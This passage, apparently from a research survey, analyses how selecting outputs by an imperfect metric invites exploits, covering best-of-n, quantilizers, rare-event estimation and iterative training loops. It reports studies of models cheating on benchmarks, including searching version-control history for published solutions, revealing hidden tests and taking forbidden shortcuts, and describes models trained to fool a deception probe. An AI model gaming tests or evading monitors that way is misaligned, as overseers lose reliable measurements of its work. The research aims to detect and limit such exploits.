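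*World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) shows that the pattern can differ between two similar tasks with the same kind of metric. The candidates were controllers for simulated bodies, trained with three different algorithms. The metric was a controller's score in a learned simulator, and the target was its score in the actual environment. The researchers measured how far the chosen controller fell short of the best one in its pool. On a running task, the shortfall shrank from 0.0011 to 0.0001 as the pool grew from 8 controllers to 32. On a walking task, it grew from 0.047 to 0.083.

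The simulator ranked the controllers well on both tasks, with rank correlations of 0.96 and 0.80. But a good overall ranking didn't guarantee a good winner, because the winner depends on errors at the very top of the ranking. Ariq and Ahmad caution that they built all the pools from the same 45 controllers per task, so the results are little evidence about newly trained ones.

### Light and heavy tails in the metric's errors

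With unlimited candidates, the outcome depends on how the metric's largest errors compare with the largest true differences in quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens to the target when we accept only outputs above a rising threshold on a metric that equals the target plus an independent error. Best-of-*n* behaves similarly as *n* grows, because an output needs a higher score to be selected.

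An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that value grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is heavy-tailed and the target has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average target among accepted outputs returns to the generator's average as selection becomes stricter, eliminating the gain from selection. If the chance of a large error instead shrinks faster than any exponential, and the target has no upper limit, the average target grows without limit.

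An output can get an extremely high score from an enormous error with ordinary quality, or from a large error combined with high quality. The first is far more likely when the error is heavy-tailed. Normally distributed errors are so rarely enormous that an extremely high score usually comes from both error and quality.

The difference is large even with a finite number of candidates. In the next table, the target has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One error has the same distribution. The other is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger value *x* with probability 1/x³.

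| Share of outputs accepted | Average target, normal error | Average target, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| 1 in a million | 3.5 | 0.03 |

When one output in ten passes, you can't tell from the target whether the metric's error is heavy-tailed. But if it is, selecting on the metric barely improves the target when only one output in a million passes.

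Kwa and colleagues examined the distribution of two reward models' scores, which gives a strong hint about the models' errors. Scores on 16,000 texts written by a Llama model looked roughly normal, while one test on random strings of tokens was ambiguous. They also used a gradient-guided search to find strings with unusually high scores. The best string scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for ordinary text, but the Llama model had only about a one in 10^582 chance of producing it, so selection would never find it.

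These results are mildly reassuring, but the theorems on thresholds assume that the error is independent of the target, and Kwa and colleagues say this assumption probably fails in practice. In Wahi's example, the overrated outputs are also bad ones, so the target ends up at 0.10, well below its starting average of 0.31. An independent error could at worst have brought it back to that average. Wahi's metric has an upper limit, so it can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense, but it still fails.

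### Drawing at random from the top

In best-of-*n*, the number of candidates determines both how good an output the developer can find and how much more likely an exploit can become. Taylor's quantilizer separates these effects because it chooses at random from the top-scoring fraction *q*, which stays fixed however many candidates there are. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, illustrates the problem with the example of a system that maximises stock market winnings without regard for whether it crashes the market.

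In practice, a developer can draw *N* candidates, keep the best *qN*, and choose one of those at random. If an exploit has base rate *p*, the *N* candidates contain *Np* exploits on average. Each has at most a 1/(qN) chance of being the final choice. Therefore:

P(the returned candidate is an exploit) ≤ Np × 1/(qN) = p/q

*N* cancels, so drawing more candidates doesn't raise the limit. The same argument, using the candidates' total harm instead of the number of exploits, gives Taylor's cap on expected harm, which is 1/q times the expected harm of an ordinary draw.

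Suppose an exploit has a base rate of one in a million and always gets the top score. If the developer draws a million candidates and picks the best, the pick is an exploit 63% of the time. If the developer instead picks at random from the best thousand (*q* = 0.001), the chance of picking an exploit is one in a thousand.

This protection lowers the score. If the metric is normally distributed and has a correlation of 0.6 with the target, the best of a million draws averages 4.9 standard deviations above the mean on the metric and 2.9 on the target, while the quantilizer averages 3.4 and 2.0. Best-of-1,000 averages 3.2 and 1.9, and like the quantilizer it makes no output more than a thousand times as likely as it is under the generator. The quantilizer therefore gains very little from its extra 999,000 draws, and a developer who wants this much protection may as well use best-of-1,000.

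Choosing *q* is as hard as choosing *n*. For Wahi's first metric, a *q* of 0.2 gives an average target of 0.79, which is higher than best-of-*n* reaches at any *n*. The average falls to 0.36 with a *q* of 0.04 and to 0.10 with a *q* of 0.005. For the metric that overrates the common output, any *q* of one half or less returns the worthless output every time.

On the New Year task with the original tests, no value of *q* works. If *q* is 0.001, 91% of the returned programs are lookup tables. If *q* is 0.1, at most 1% are lookup tables, but about 99% fail the tests. The cap limits both exploits and honest successes, so it can't help when honest successes are rarer than exploits.

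#### Softening the choice

Soft best-of-*n*, which Aminian and colleagues analyse, gives every candidate some chance of being selected, proportional to e^(β × score). The parameter β controls how strongly the score affects selection. A very large β reproduces ordinary best-of-*n*, and when β is zero, every candidate is equally likely to be selected.

For scores between 0 and R, this rule also limits how much more likely any output can become, regardless of the number of candidates. Every candidate's weight is between 1 and e^(βR), so with *N* candidates each has at most an e^(βR)/N chance of being selected. Since the *N* candidates contain *Np* exploits on average, the chance of returning one is at most p × e^(βR). With R = 1 and β = 6.9, no output becomes more than about a thousand times as likely as in a single draw from the generator. Aminian and colleagues find that softening reduces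 the damage from over-optimization, especially when the metric is poor.

### Pessimistic selection

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) works out how much quality best-of-*n* can lose to a metric's errors. It measures those errors by ε², the metric's mean squared error on the generator's ordinary outputs.

Part of their result follows from the *n*-fold limit. Squared error is never negative, so we can treat it as a harm. If its average is ε² before selection, it is at most Nε² after selection from *N* candidates. An average error can't exceed the square root of the average squared error, so the average error after selection is at most √N × ε. If the typical error ε is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, this limit is 0.1 with 100 candidates. With 10,000 candidates it is 1, the largest error possible on that scale.

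Huang and colleagues prove that, for some combinations of generator, metric and target, the loss does grow about this fast. But with too few candidates, the developer may never see a good output. Even with the best number of candidates, the loss can be proportional to ε^(2/3), while an ideal rule achieves a loss proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001 and we ignore the other factors in the bounds, these losses are 0.01 and 0.001.

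Their alternative is called InferenceTimePessimism. It multiplies each output's original probability by:

(score − λ)/β, or zero if the score is below λ

The developer chooses β, and the algorithm estimates λ from a batch of candidates so that the new probabilities add up to 1. It then considers the candidates in turn, accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first one it accepts. If scores range from 0 to R, no output becomes more than about R/β times as likely. Under a KL penalty with the same β, the limit is e^(R/β) times. When R is 1 and β is 0.05, an output can become at most about 20 times as likely under this rule, compared with about 500 million times under the KL penalty.

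With the right β, the rule provably achieves the smallest possible loss, up to a constant factor. The guarantee for any fixed β never gets worse as candidates are added, though performance that starts above the guaranteed level can still fall to it. For Wahi's first metric, a β of 0.05 gives an average target of 0.75 with unlimited candidates, compared with 0.10 for best-of-*n*. A β of 0.005 gives only 0.34, so the developer still has to choose β well, and the best choice depends on the metric's error, which she may not know.

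Huang and colleagues tested the rule with four reward models and up to 8,192 answers per question from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. The table gives the percentage improvement in accuracy over a single answer for the smallest and largest reward models.

| Questions | Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | smallest | −5.6 | 0.9 |
| GSM8K | largest | 13.1 | 12.4 |
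| MATH (harder maths) | smallest | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| MATH | largest | 21.7 | 26.7 |

The rule clearly helped on GSM8K with the smallest reward model, where best-of-*n* made the answers worse than a single draw. Many of the other differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The comparison also somewhat favours the new rule, which used the best β for each case, while best-of-*n* always used all 8,192 answers. Best-of-*n* with a well-chosen number of candidates would have been a stronger baseline.

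#### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that InferenceTimePessimism is too conservative because it holds back all unusual answers equally, including good ones. Their method, "caution", subtracts a separate penalty from each answer's score and picks the answer with the highest result.

To calculate the penalty, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers from the generator. The network's prediction error is larger on answers unlike those it was trained on, so they use that error as the penalty. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format first among a thousand candidates. With the penalty, the answer dropped to 996th place.

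The tests of caution used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and up to 512 candidate answers per question. The prediction network was trained only on GSM8K questions. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy at any number of candidates, followed by the accuracy at 512, in percent.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Caution | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, 71.5 | 82.6, 81.1 | 81.3, 80.3 |
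| MATH-500 | 11.5, 8.5 | 12.3, 10.1 | 13.6, 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3, 1.7 | 18.5, 11.0 | 22.9, 22.1 |

Caution greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K and did better than the reward model alone on every set. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked even better. Using the reward model's score made selection worse there, and subtracting a penalty only partly offset the harm.

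The extra computation is modest, about as much as running the reward model again. Quality may suffer more on tasks that need an unusual answer, because caution penalises a brilliant answer for being unfamiliar just as it penalises an exploit. A more accurate prediction network doesn't solve this. In the experiments, larger networks predicted the activations better but selected slightly worse answers. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the larger networks predicting the activations for unfamiliar answers too well.

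Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats ordinary best-of-*n*, but only in a simplified linear setting with strong assumptions. The method changes the metric but not the selection rule, so an exploit that survives the penalty can still become *n* times as likely. A lookup table might well survive, since it is ordinary code and would probably resemble the prediction network's training data.

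## Does the protection last when there are millions of candidates?

With a million candidates, selecting from a fixed generator protects only against exploits that are much rarer than one in a million. If each candidate has probability *p* of being an exploit that outscores everything else, an exploit is more likely than not to win once the number of candidates exceeds about 0.7/*p*. (The 0.7 is log 2, from setting the chance of at least one exploit to one half.) That threshold is 7,000 candidates for a base rate of one in ten thousand and 700,000 for one in a million. Whether the protection lasts is hard to predict because *p* is hard to estimate.

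### What a clean audit shows

Suppose a developer draws *N* programs, inspects every one and finds no exploit. If the base rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − p)^N, which is 5% when *p* is about 3/*N*. She can therefore be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3/*N*.

If she wants to pick the best of 10,000 programs and keep the risk of an exploit under 1%, she needs *p* to be below one in a million. That takes a clean audit of about 3 million programs. By this standard, the audit is always 300 times as large as the selection:

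| Candidates (*n*) | Base rate at which the exploit wins half the time | Base rate that keeps the risk at 1% | Clean samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 140 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

She can avoid most of the inspecting by splitting three million programs into 300 batches of 10,000 and inspecting only the winner of each batch, the program with the highest score. If none of the 300 winners is an exploit, then by the same rule the chance that the next winner is an exploit is below 1%. But she still has to draw and score three million programs, and the result covers only this prompt and this metric. For a single selection, inspecting the one program she is about to use would be far less work. An audit makes sense when she will select from the same generator many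 times and can't inspect every winner.

All of this assumes that she can recognise an exploit. If her detector catches only half of them, a clean audit limits *p* to 6/*N* instead of 3/*N*, so she needs twice as many samples for the same limit. False alarms may be a bigger problem. A detector that wrongly flags one legitimate program in a thousand raises about 3,000 false alarms in an audit of three million, and somebody has to check every flagged program to find the two or three real exploits that may be among them. If the detector never catches a certain kind of exploit, no number of clean samples limits the base rate of that kind.

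The same arithmetic limits how well the detector can be checked. In Thaman's benchmark, fixed rules search each run's log for forbidden shortcuts. A manual check of 50 runs that the rules had not flagged found no missed exploits, but by the 3/*N* rule, up to 6% of such runs could still contain one. Thaman calls the published exploit rates lower bounds. Reading the models' reasoning would help only partly, because models with visible reasoning stated no rationale for 28% of their exploits.

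An audit that checks only a few answers per request can miss harmful ones that appear among thousands. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

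Another language model judged these answers, and with 10,000 answers per request, even a very accurate judge can produce such a result by mistake. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests. The Olmo result suggests that this judge makes fewer mistakes than that. If every flag on Olmo's answers were a mistake, and the mistakes were spread evenly over the requests, the judge would be wrong only about once in 50,000 answers. It could still make more mistakes on the other models' answers.

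### Estimating a rare exploit from fewer samples

Statisticians can estimate a small probability with fewer samples than it would take to observe the event directly. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which draws from a second model that produces the event more often and then corrects the estimate for the difference between the two models. To build the second model, they compare the original model's activations on harmful and harmless examples. They then add the average difference to its activations while it writes, which makes harmful answers more likely.

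Each harmful answer from this altered model is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and each such answer is a thousand times less likely under the original. The estimate for the original model is then 0.1 × 0.001, or one in ten thousand. With 500 samples, the altered model produces about 50 harmful answers, whereas the original model would probably produce none. The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

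Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, go further by training the second model's weights to make the event common. They estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For the rarest events on the smaller model, estimates from 128 samples were usually within a factor of about 16 of the true value, though training the second model took additional computation. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model. They pause many half-written answers at intervals, copy those that seem to be heading for the event, and drop some of the others. Each copy carries a smaller weight, so the estimate is correct on average even if the guesses about where an answer is heading are poor.

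These methods could make it feasible to audit for a known exploit, at least for a developer who has access to the model's weights. They all need a test that recognises the exploit, so the test's errors affect their results. Importance sampling can also give an estimate that looks stable but is far too low if the exploit can happen in several ways and the altered model has learned only one of them.

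Developers can't write a test for an exploit that nobody has thought of. A partial solution is to estimate how often the generator produces outputs with extremely high scores on the metric, and to read those outputs. This would give the developer an idea of what might win among a million candidates without drawing all million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that searching for a failure directly, for example by optimizing prompts until one appears, shows where and how a model fails but not how probable the failure is.

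### Forecasting from a small evaluation

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures among tens of thousands of queries from an evaluation of a few hundred. For each query, they measured the probability that one answer shows the unwanted behaviour, which they call the elicitation probability. It is a base rate measured separately for each prompt. Their method has five steps:

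1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each of *m* queries.
2. Turn each one into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with *p*.
3. For each of the ten highest scores, note the share *S* of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line through these ten points: log S = aψ + b.
5. To forecast the riskiest of *n* queries, set *S* to 1/*n*, solve for ψ, and convert it back with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

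The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. For a wide class of distributions, the maximum of many independent draws approximately follows one of three standard distributions. If it follows the Gumbel distribution, log S falls along a straight line for high scores.

Suppose that among 1,000 queries the riskiest has an elicitation probability of 10^−4, the tenth riskiest has 10^−6, and those between them lie on the line. Each time the share of queries shrinks tenfold, the size of the exponent shrinks by a third, as it does here from 6 to 4. The forecast for the riskiest of 10,000 queries is therefore about 10^−2.7, or one in 460, and for the riskiest of 100,000 it is about 10^−1.8, or one in 60.

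The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. They used evaluations of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. With 1,000 evaluation queries, the average error was between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time.

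Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of their forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the truth. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. These large misses matter more than the typical error to someone deciding how many candidates are safe.

They also forecast the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour when a model answers each query once. Their forecasts extrapolated from 1,000 queries to as many as 500,000, and were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

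Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, because a computer can calculate that without sampling. One sentence can be far rarer than the kind of answer it belongs to, as with the shuffled lookup tables earlier. In a smaller experiment, the researchers drew 100 to 500 answers per query and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. These forecasts, for up to 10,000 queries, had an average error of only about 0.17 orders of magnitude. But a few hundred answers are too few to measure probabilities much below one in a few hundred, so this is weak evidence about very rare behaviour.

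#### What would have to hold for exploits

The method can't forecast what happens when a developer draws a million candidates from a single prompt, because it extrapolates from a set of elicitation probabilities and a single prompt has only one base rate. It could help a company that selects separately for many tasks. Each task would take the place of a query, and the method would forecast the exploit's base rate on the most vulnerable task.

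This would work only if the later tasks came from the same distribution as the evaluated ones and the company knew which exploit to look for. The company would also need to measure base rates far below one in a thousand on individual tasks, perhaps by importance sampling. Angell and colleagues combined the two ideas for harmful answers, using estimates on 30% of their queries to predict the worst-case risk on the other 70%. This worked well, but the company would have to extrapolate much further.

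The base rates would also have to vary smoothly from task to task, and with exploits they may not. If one task in 5,000 has a test file that any program can overwrite, an evaluation of 1,000 tasks will probably contain no such task. The ten highest scores will then all come from tasks without this flaw, and the line through them will not reflect it.

Even if all these conditions hold, an error in *p* causes an error of the same factor in the safe number of candidates. If that factor is 50, the real limit could be 200 candidates when the forecast is 10,000. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes a model to make its tail risk easier to forecast accurately, but the fine-tuned model is a different generator.

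### How common exploits are in current models

On hard tasks, current models exploit metrics far more often than once in a million attempts. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests the capabilities of new AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. The answer depended mostly on how METR scored cheating:

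| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed a task's hidden tests. METR gives no overall cheating rate in its post, but the rate was the highest it had detected in any public model running on the same agent software. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks, so every attempt on those tasks must have involved cheating. There were probably few attempts per task, but with a base rate that high, the protection fails even with best-of-2.

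In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine coding models 20 real tasks from the open-source projects Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, with three attempts each. Programmers solved these tasks long ago, so a model can try to find the published solution instead of working one out. Gui blocked the network and removed all later versions of the code, but nearly every model still looked for the published solution. Some searched the project's history for later changes, some searched the raw storage of the version-control system, and some searched the whole disk.

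The models differed widely in how often they searched for the solution. MiniMax M3.1 Flash did so on nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, and Kimi K2.7 Code on only one, a build problem for which Gui considers checking the installed packages normal engineering. Claude Opus 4.8 also checked them on that task, but made no suspicious search on any of the 20 tasks. That result covers only 60 attempts, so its average rate of suspicious searches on such tasks could still be as high as 5%.

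These results don't give a base rate for ordinary work, because Gui chose the tasks for their difficulty. The sandbox also contained no solution to find, so searching for one couldn't raise the score. In an environment like this, best-of-*n* gains nothing from such searches, however often the model makes them.

Thaman reports sample sizes along with the rates, so the crossing point can be roughly calculated. On the harder versions of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 took a forbidden shortcut in 1.2% of runs and OpenAI's o3 in 19.6%. If the shortcuts always outscored honest work and were equally likely on every task, an exploit would be more likely than not to win with 58 candidates from Opus 4.5 or four from o3. Thaman also made the environment harder to exploit, for example by hiding files that the models didn't need to read. This reduced the average rate across all 13 models from 6.5% to 0.8%,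 with almost no loss of honest performance. Under the same assumptions, that large improvement only moves the crossing point from 11 candidates to 87.

### Why a better generator may be more dangerous

Some exploits are rare in weak models only because they take skill. In one of Gui's runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that people who build benchmarks often copy a whole project and then revert it to an earlier version. It suspected that the copy still contained the solution, so it searched for stored changes that no branch pointed to any longer. A model that doesn't know how version control stores data would rarely try this.

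More skill also makes honest solutions more common, and on an easy task that may matter more. The share of exploits among passing programs depends on how common exploits and honest solutions each are, as in the New Year example. But people tend to give stronger models harder tasks, and the exploit rate may be higher on those even if the model has improved on every task it could already do.

Earlier training is another reason. Developers train many coding models with reinforcement learning on real projects and their hidden tests, and Gui argues that the models learned to search for solutions in environments where one had been left behind. Gui studied only the finished models, so this is an interpretation. It would explain why the models kept searching in a sandbox that had nothing to find, and it fits the higher exploit rates that other researchers have found after reinforcement learning.

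If Gui is right, keeping the weights fixed during selection doesn't undo the effects of earlier training on similar metrics. Suppose an exploit has a base rate of one in ten million in a newly pretrained model, and training on other coding tasks makes it a thousand times as common before selection begins. The crossing point then falls from about 7 million candidates to about 7,000. However, training can also lower *p*. Gui notes that users caught earlier Claude models looking up solutions in this way, but Opus 4.8 did not do so.

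### Counting the candidates

The number of candidates that matters for these formulas may be smaller or larger than the number somebody draws. It is smaller when the draws depend on each other. Suppose a system writes 100 outlines and turns each into 100 programs, and whether a program is an exploit depends only on its outline. With a base rate of one in ten thousand, 10,000 independent programs would include an exploit 63% of the time. These 10,000 programs include one only 1% of the time, because there are really only 100 draws. (When there is one, there are a hundred.)

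Similarity between programs doesn't have this effect by itself. A generator that writes nearly the same honest program 99 times out of 100 can still make independent draws, and *p* already reflects the lack of variety.

Dependence between candidates makes selection safer but weakens an audit. If every 100 of three million inspected programs share an outline, they count as only 30,000, and a clean result limits *p* to one in ten thousand instead of one in a million. Research methods probably have the same problem, since fifty variants of one idea for making a model safer may all exploit a benchmark in the same way, or none of them may.

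Varying the prompt can have a much larger effect in the other direction. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in 7 million with the original wording and one in 700 with the riskiest rewording. (Ordinary sampling can confirm the second figure, but 10,000 samples are far too few to check the first.)

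If we treat the harmful answer as an exploit, 10,000 draws with the original wording have about a 0.14% chance of including one. If we split those draws equally among all 26 wordings, the share from the riskiest wording alone has a 42% chance of including one. Reaching the same chance with only the original wording would take nearly 4 million draws.

The *n*-fold limit still holds, because a mixture of prompts is a different generator whose base rate is the average over the prompts. Someone might audit one wording and wrongly assume that the result covers the others.

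Raising the temperature can have a similar effect. At a temperature of 1.5, sampling raises each token's probability to the power of two thirds and then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose an exploit requires the generator to pick the less likely of two tokens three times, and each pick has a probability of one in a thousand at a temperature of 1. The higher temperature makes each pick about ten times as likely, so the base rate of the exploit rises from one in a billion to about one in a million.

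Combining models also averages their base rates. If each of eight models writes an eighth of the candidates, and one of them produces an exploit once in a thousand draws, the pool's base rate is at least one in 8,000, even if the other seven never produce it. A developer who mixes models, prompts or temperatures to get more varied candidates therefore has to audit the same mixture she selects from.

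## When is the generator no longer fixed?

The generator stops being fixed when its weights or prompt change between batches. The *n*-fold limit then applies only to the generator that produced the latest batch, and that generator may propose exploits far more often than the original did. Exploits can also be common when the weights and prompt stay the same during selection, either because the generator has information about the metric and uses it to propose exploits, or because a candidate is a training method that optimizes the metric.

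| What happens | Upper limit on the chance of returning an exploit |
|---|---|
| Selected outputs become training data | n^T times the original base rate after *T* rounds, if each new generator exactly reproduces the last selection |
| Scores or past winners go into the prompt | *n* times the base rate under the new prompt |
| The generator knows the metric | *n* times a base rate that includes deliberate exploits |
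| A candidate trains on the metric | *n* times the chance that a proposal, once somebody runs it, produces an exploit |

### Training on the winners

Suppose a developer runs best-of-100 many times, fine-tunes the model on the winners, and repeats the process with the new model. If the new model reproduces the distribution of winners exactly, each of its outputs is equivalent to the best of 100 from the original model, so the best of 100 new outputs is equivalent to the best of 10,000 original ones. *BOND* (2024), which trains language models to imitate best-of-*n*, gives the general rule that *T* rounds turn best-of-*n* into best-of-*n*^*T*. Five rounds with 100 candidates can therefore make an exploit up to 10^10 times as likely as it was in the original model.

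The next table shows how often the model produces an exploit that always gets the top score, for two original base rates.

| Rounds | One in 10,000 | One in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.00001% |
| 2 | 63% | 0.001% |
| 3 | nearly 100% | 0.1% |
| 4 | nearly 100% | 9.5% |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 99.995% |

If the developer collects 1,000 winners per round, the five rounds together take 500,000 draws. With a fixed generator, a single selection of the same strength would take ten billion draws.

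Real fine-tuning only approximates this calculation, partly because the model learns from a finite sample. With a base rate of one in a billion, the 100,000 draws in the first round have only a one in 10,000 chance of including the exploit. If the model could learn nothing beyond the texts it was trained on, it would almost certainly lose the exploit for good. In the rare run where the exploit did appear, two more rounds would make it nearly universal. But models also generalize, and because their weights are shared, training can make an exploit more common even if no winner contained it. So n^T is a rough guide for a real model, not a strict limit.

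Some common practices slow the growth. In one experiment in *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026), a model learned from an improved version for only ten training steps and did not fully match it. *Faster WIND* (2024) describes a version of BOND that updates the reference model as a moving average, so each round builds on a blend of older and newer models. Developers may also reuse old data. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) trains controllers on the winners of best-of-100 searches and gives data from *j* rounds earlier a weight of 0.8^j. By the fifth round, the newest winners have about 30% of the total weight.

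Mixing in data from outside the loop slows it further. Suppose selected outputs make up 30% of each round's training data and ordinary outputs from the original model make up the rest. After five rounds, an exploit's share of outputs can grow by a factor of at most about 25 million instead of ten billion, so an exploit that started at one in a billion can make up at most 2.5% of outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) analyses both kinds of loop and shows that training only on selected outputs makes the variety of outputs collapse. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) describes adding real data in every round as an effective way to keep such loops stable.

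Developers can also train a model specifically to do well under best-of-*n*, as *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes. They then deploy it with the same selection rule. The deployed generator is fixed, but its base rates already reflect training on the metric, so measurements taken before that training no longer apply.

### Feeding results back through the prompt

Without changing the weights, a developer can make each batch build on earlier ones by putting scores or the best earlier outputs into the prompt. In evolutionary program search, for example, a language model repeatedly alters and combines the highest-scoring programs found so far.

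The exploit that overwrites three test files shows how much difference this makes. The model tampers with each file once in a thousand programs, so with a fixed prompt the developer needs about 700 million draws for an even chance of seeing the full exploit. Now suppose the metric gives partial marks, and the developer draws 1,000 programs at a time and shows the model the best one so far. If the model keeps any tampering in that program and otherwise writes as before, a batch has a 95% chance of producing the first tampered file, an 86% chance of producing the second and a 63% chance of producing the third. The full exploit then takes just under four batches on average, or about 3,800 draws.

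The *np* limit holds in every batch, as long as *p* is the base rate under that batch's prompt. Once the prompt includes a program with two tampered files, *p* for the full exploit rises from one in a billion to one in a thousand. An audit of the original prompt would have measured only the one-in-a-billion rate.

Wahi reports that in one production system, a revised prompt raised a judge model's pass rate for the system's reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary the judge favored, and the system's precision at identifying defects didn't change. A revised prompt affects every later task that uses it. People can read the prompt, but even one new line can have effects that are hard to foresee. Limiting the number of edits per round doesn't limit how far the prompt can drift over many rounds.

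Feedback can also make exploits rarer. When Liu and colleagues tested iterative prompting on the real regulations, they added rules against loopholes that had already been used, which probably had this effect.

### A generator that knows the metric

A generator with information about how its outputs will be scored can search for flaws in the metric and propose outputs that exploit them. Suppose the weekday developer pastes her test file into the prompt, and the share of programs that are lookup tables rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200. With the speed bonus, best-of-100 now returns a lookup table 39% of the time instead of 1%.

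This differs from training on the metric because the weights don't change. The *np* limit still holds, with *p* at one in 200, and an audit still works if it uses the prompt with the test file in it. But *p* is usually expected to be small because a candidate would have to hit the flaw by accident, and that reason no longer applies.

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the prompt included the scoring rubric, so even the untrained model had the criteria for earning points. That may partly explain why best-of-*n* found so many loopholes with so few plans. The researchers didn't ask for loopholes in that prompt. When they did ask for them directly, the model often refused, but it almost never refused to write a plan that would score well.

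A model can know the rubric without knowing the evaluator's mistakes. Liu and colleagues also tested whether the model could predict which of two plans the simulator would score higher, and it couldn't reliably. They take this as evidence that the model was exploiting the regulations and not quirks of the simulator.

### Candidates that train on the metric

When the candidates are research methods, a candidate can itself include training. Suppose a laboratory wants a model that doesn't deceive its users, and it measures deception with a probe on the model's activations. A language model proposes 100 training methods, five of which add the probe's score to the training loss. The laboratory runs all 100 and keeps the model with the best probe score.

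A proposal to train a model against a probe is a paragraph of ordinary text, and many human researchers would suggest the same idea. But running it passes gradients through the probe, and this optimization can find changes that random sampling would practically never hit. The resulting model may therefore contain an exploit that no generator would have sampled.

The *np* limit still holds if we treat writing a method and running it as one process. If half of the methods with the probe in the loss produce a model that fools the probe, this process has a base rate of 2.5%. A hundred candidates will then include at least one such model 92% of the time, and such a model will probably win, because the other methods don't optimize the score directly. The laboratory could not have learned this base rate by reading the proposals in advance, even thousands of them, because the exploit only arises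 during training.

A method can also include its own selection step. If it trains 50 versions of a model and submits the one that scores best on the metric, it counts as 50 candidates. This is usually a smaller problem than using gradients, because it raises *n* by a known factor and doesn't change *p*.

### A search by automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents propose alignment methods and chose among the methods by benchmark scores. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog first published the study in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Earlier, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented another agent that fixes safety failures by fine-tuning.

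The study covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed method trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in total, and the winner for a typical failure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. These methods weren't all independent ideas; on sycophancy, for example, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

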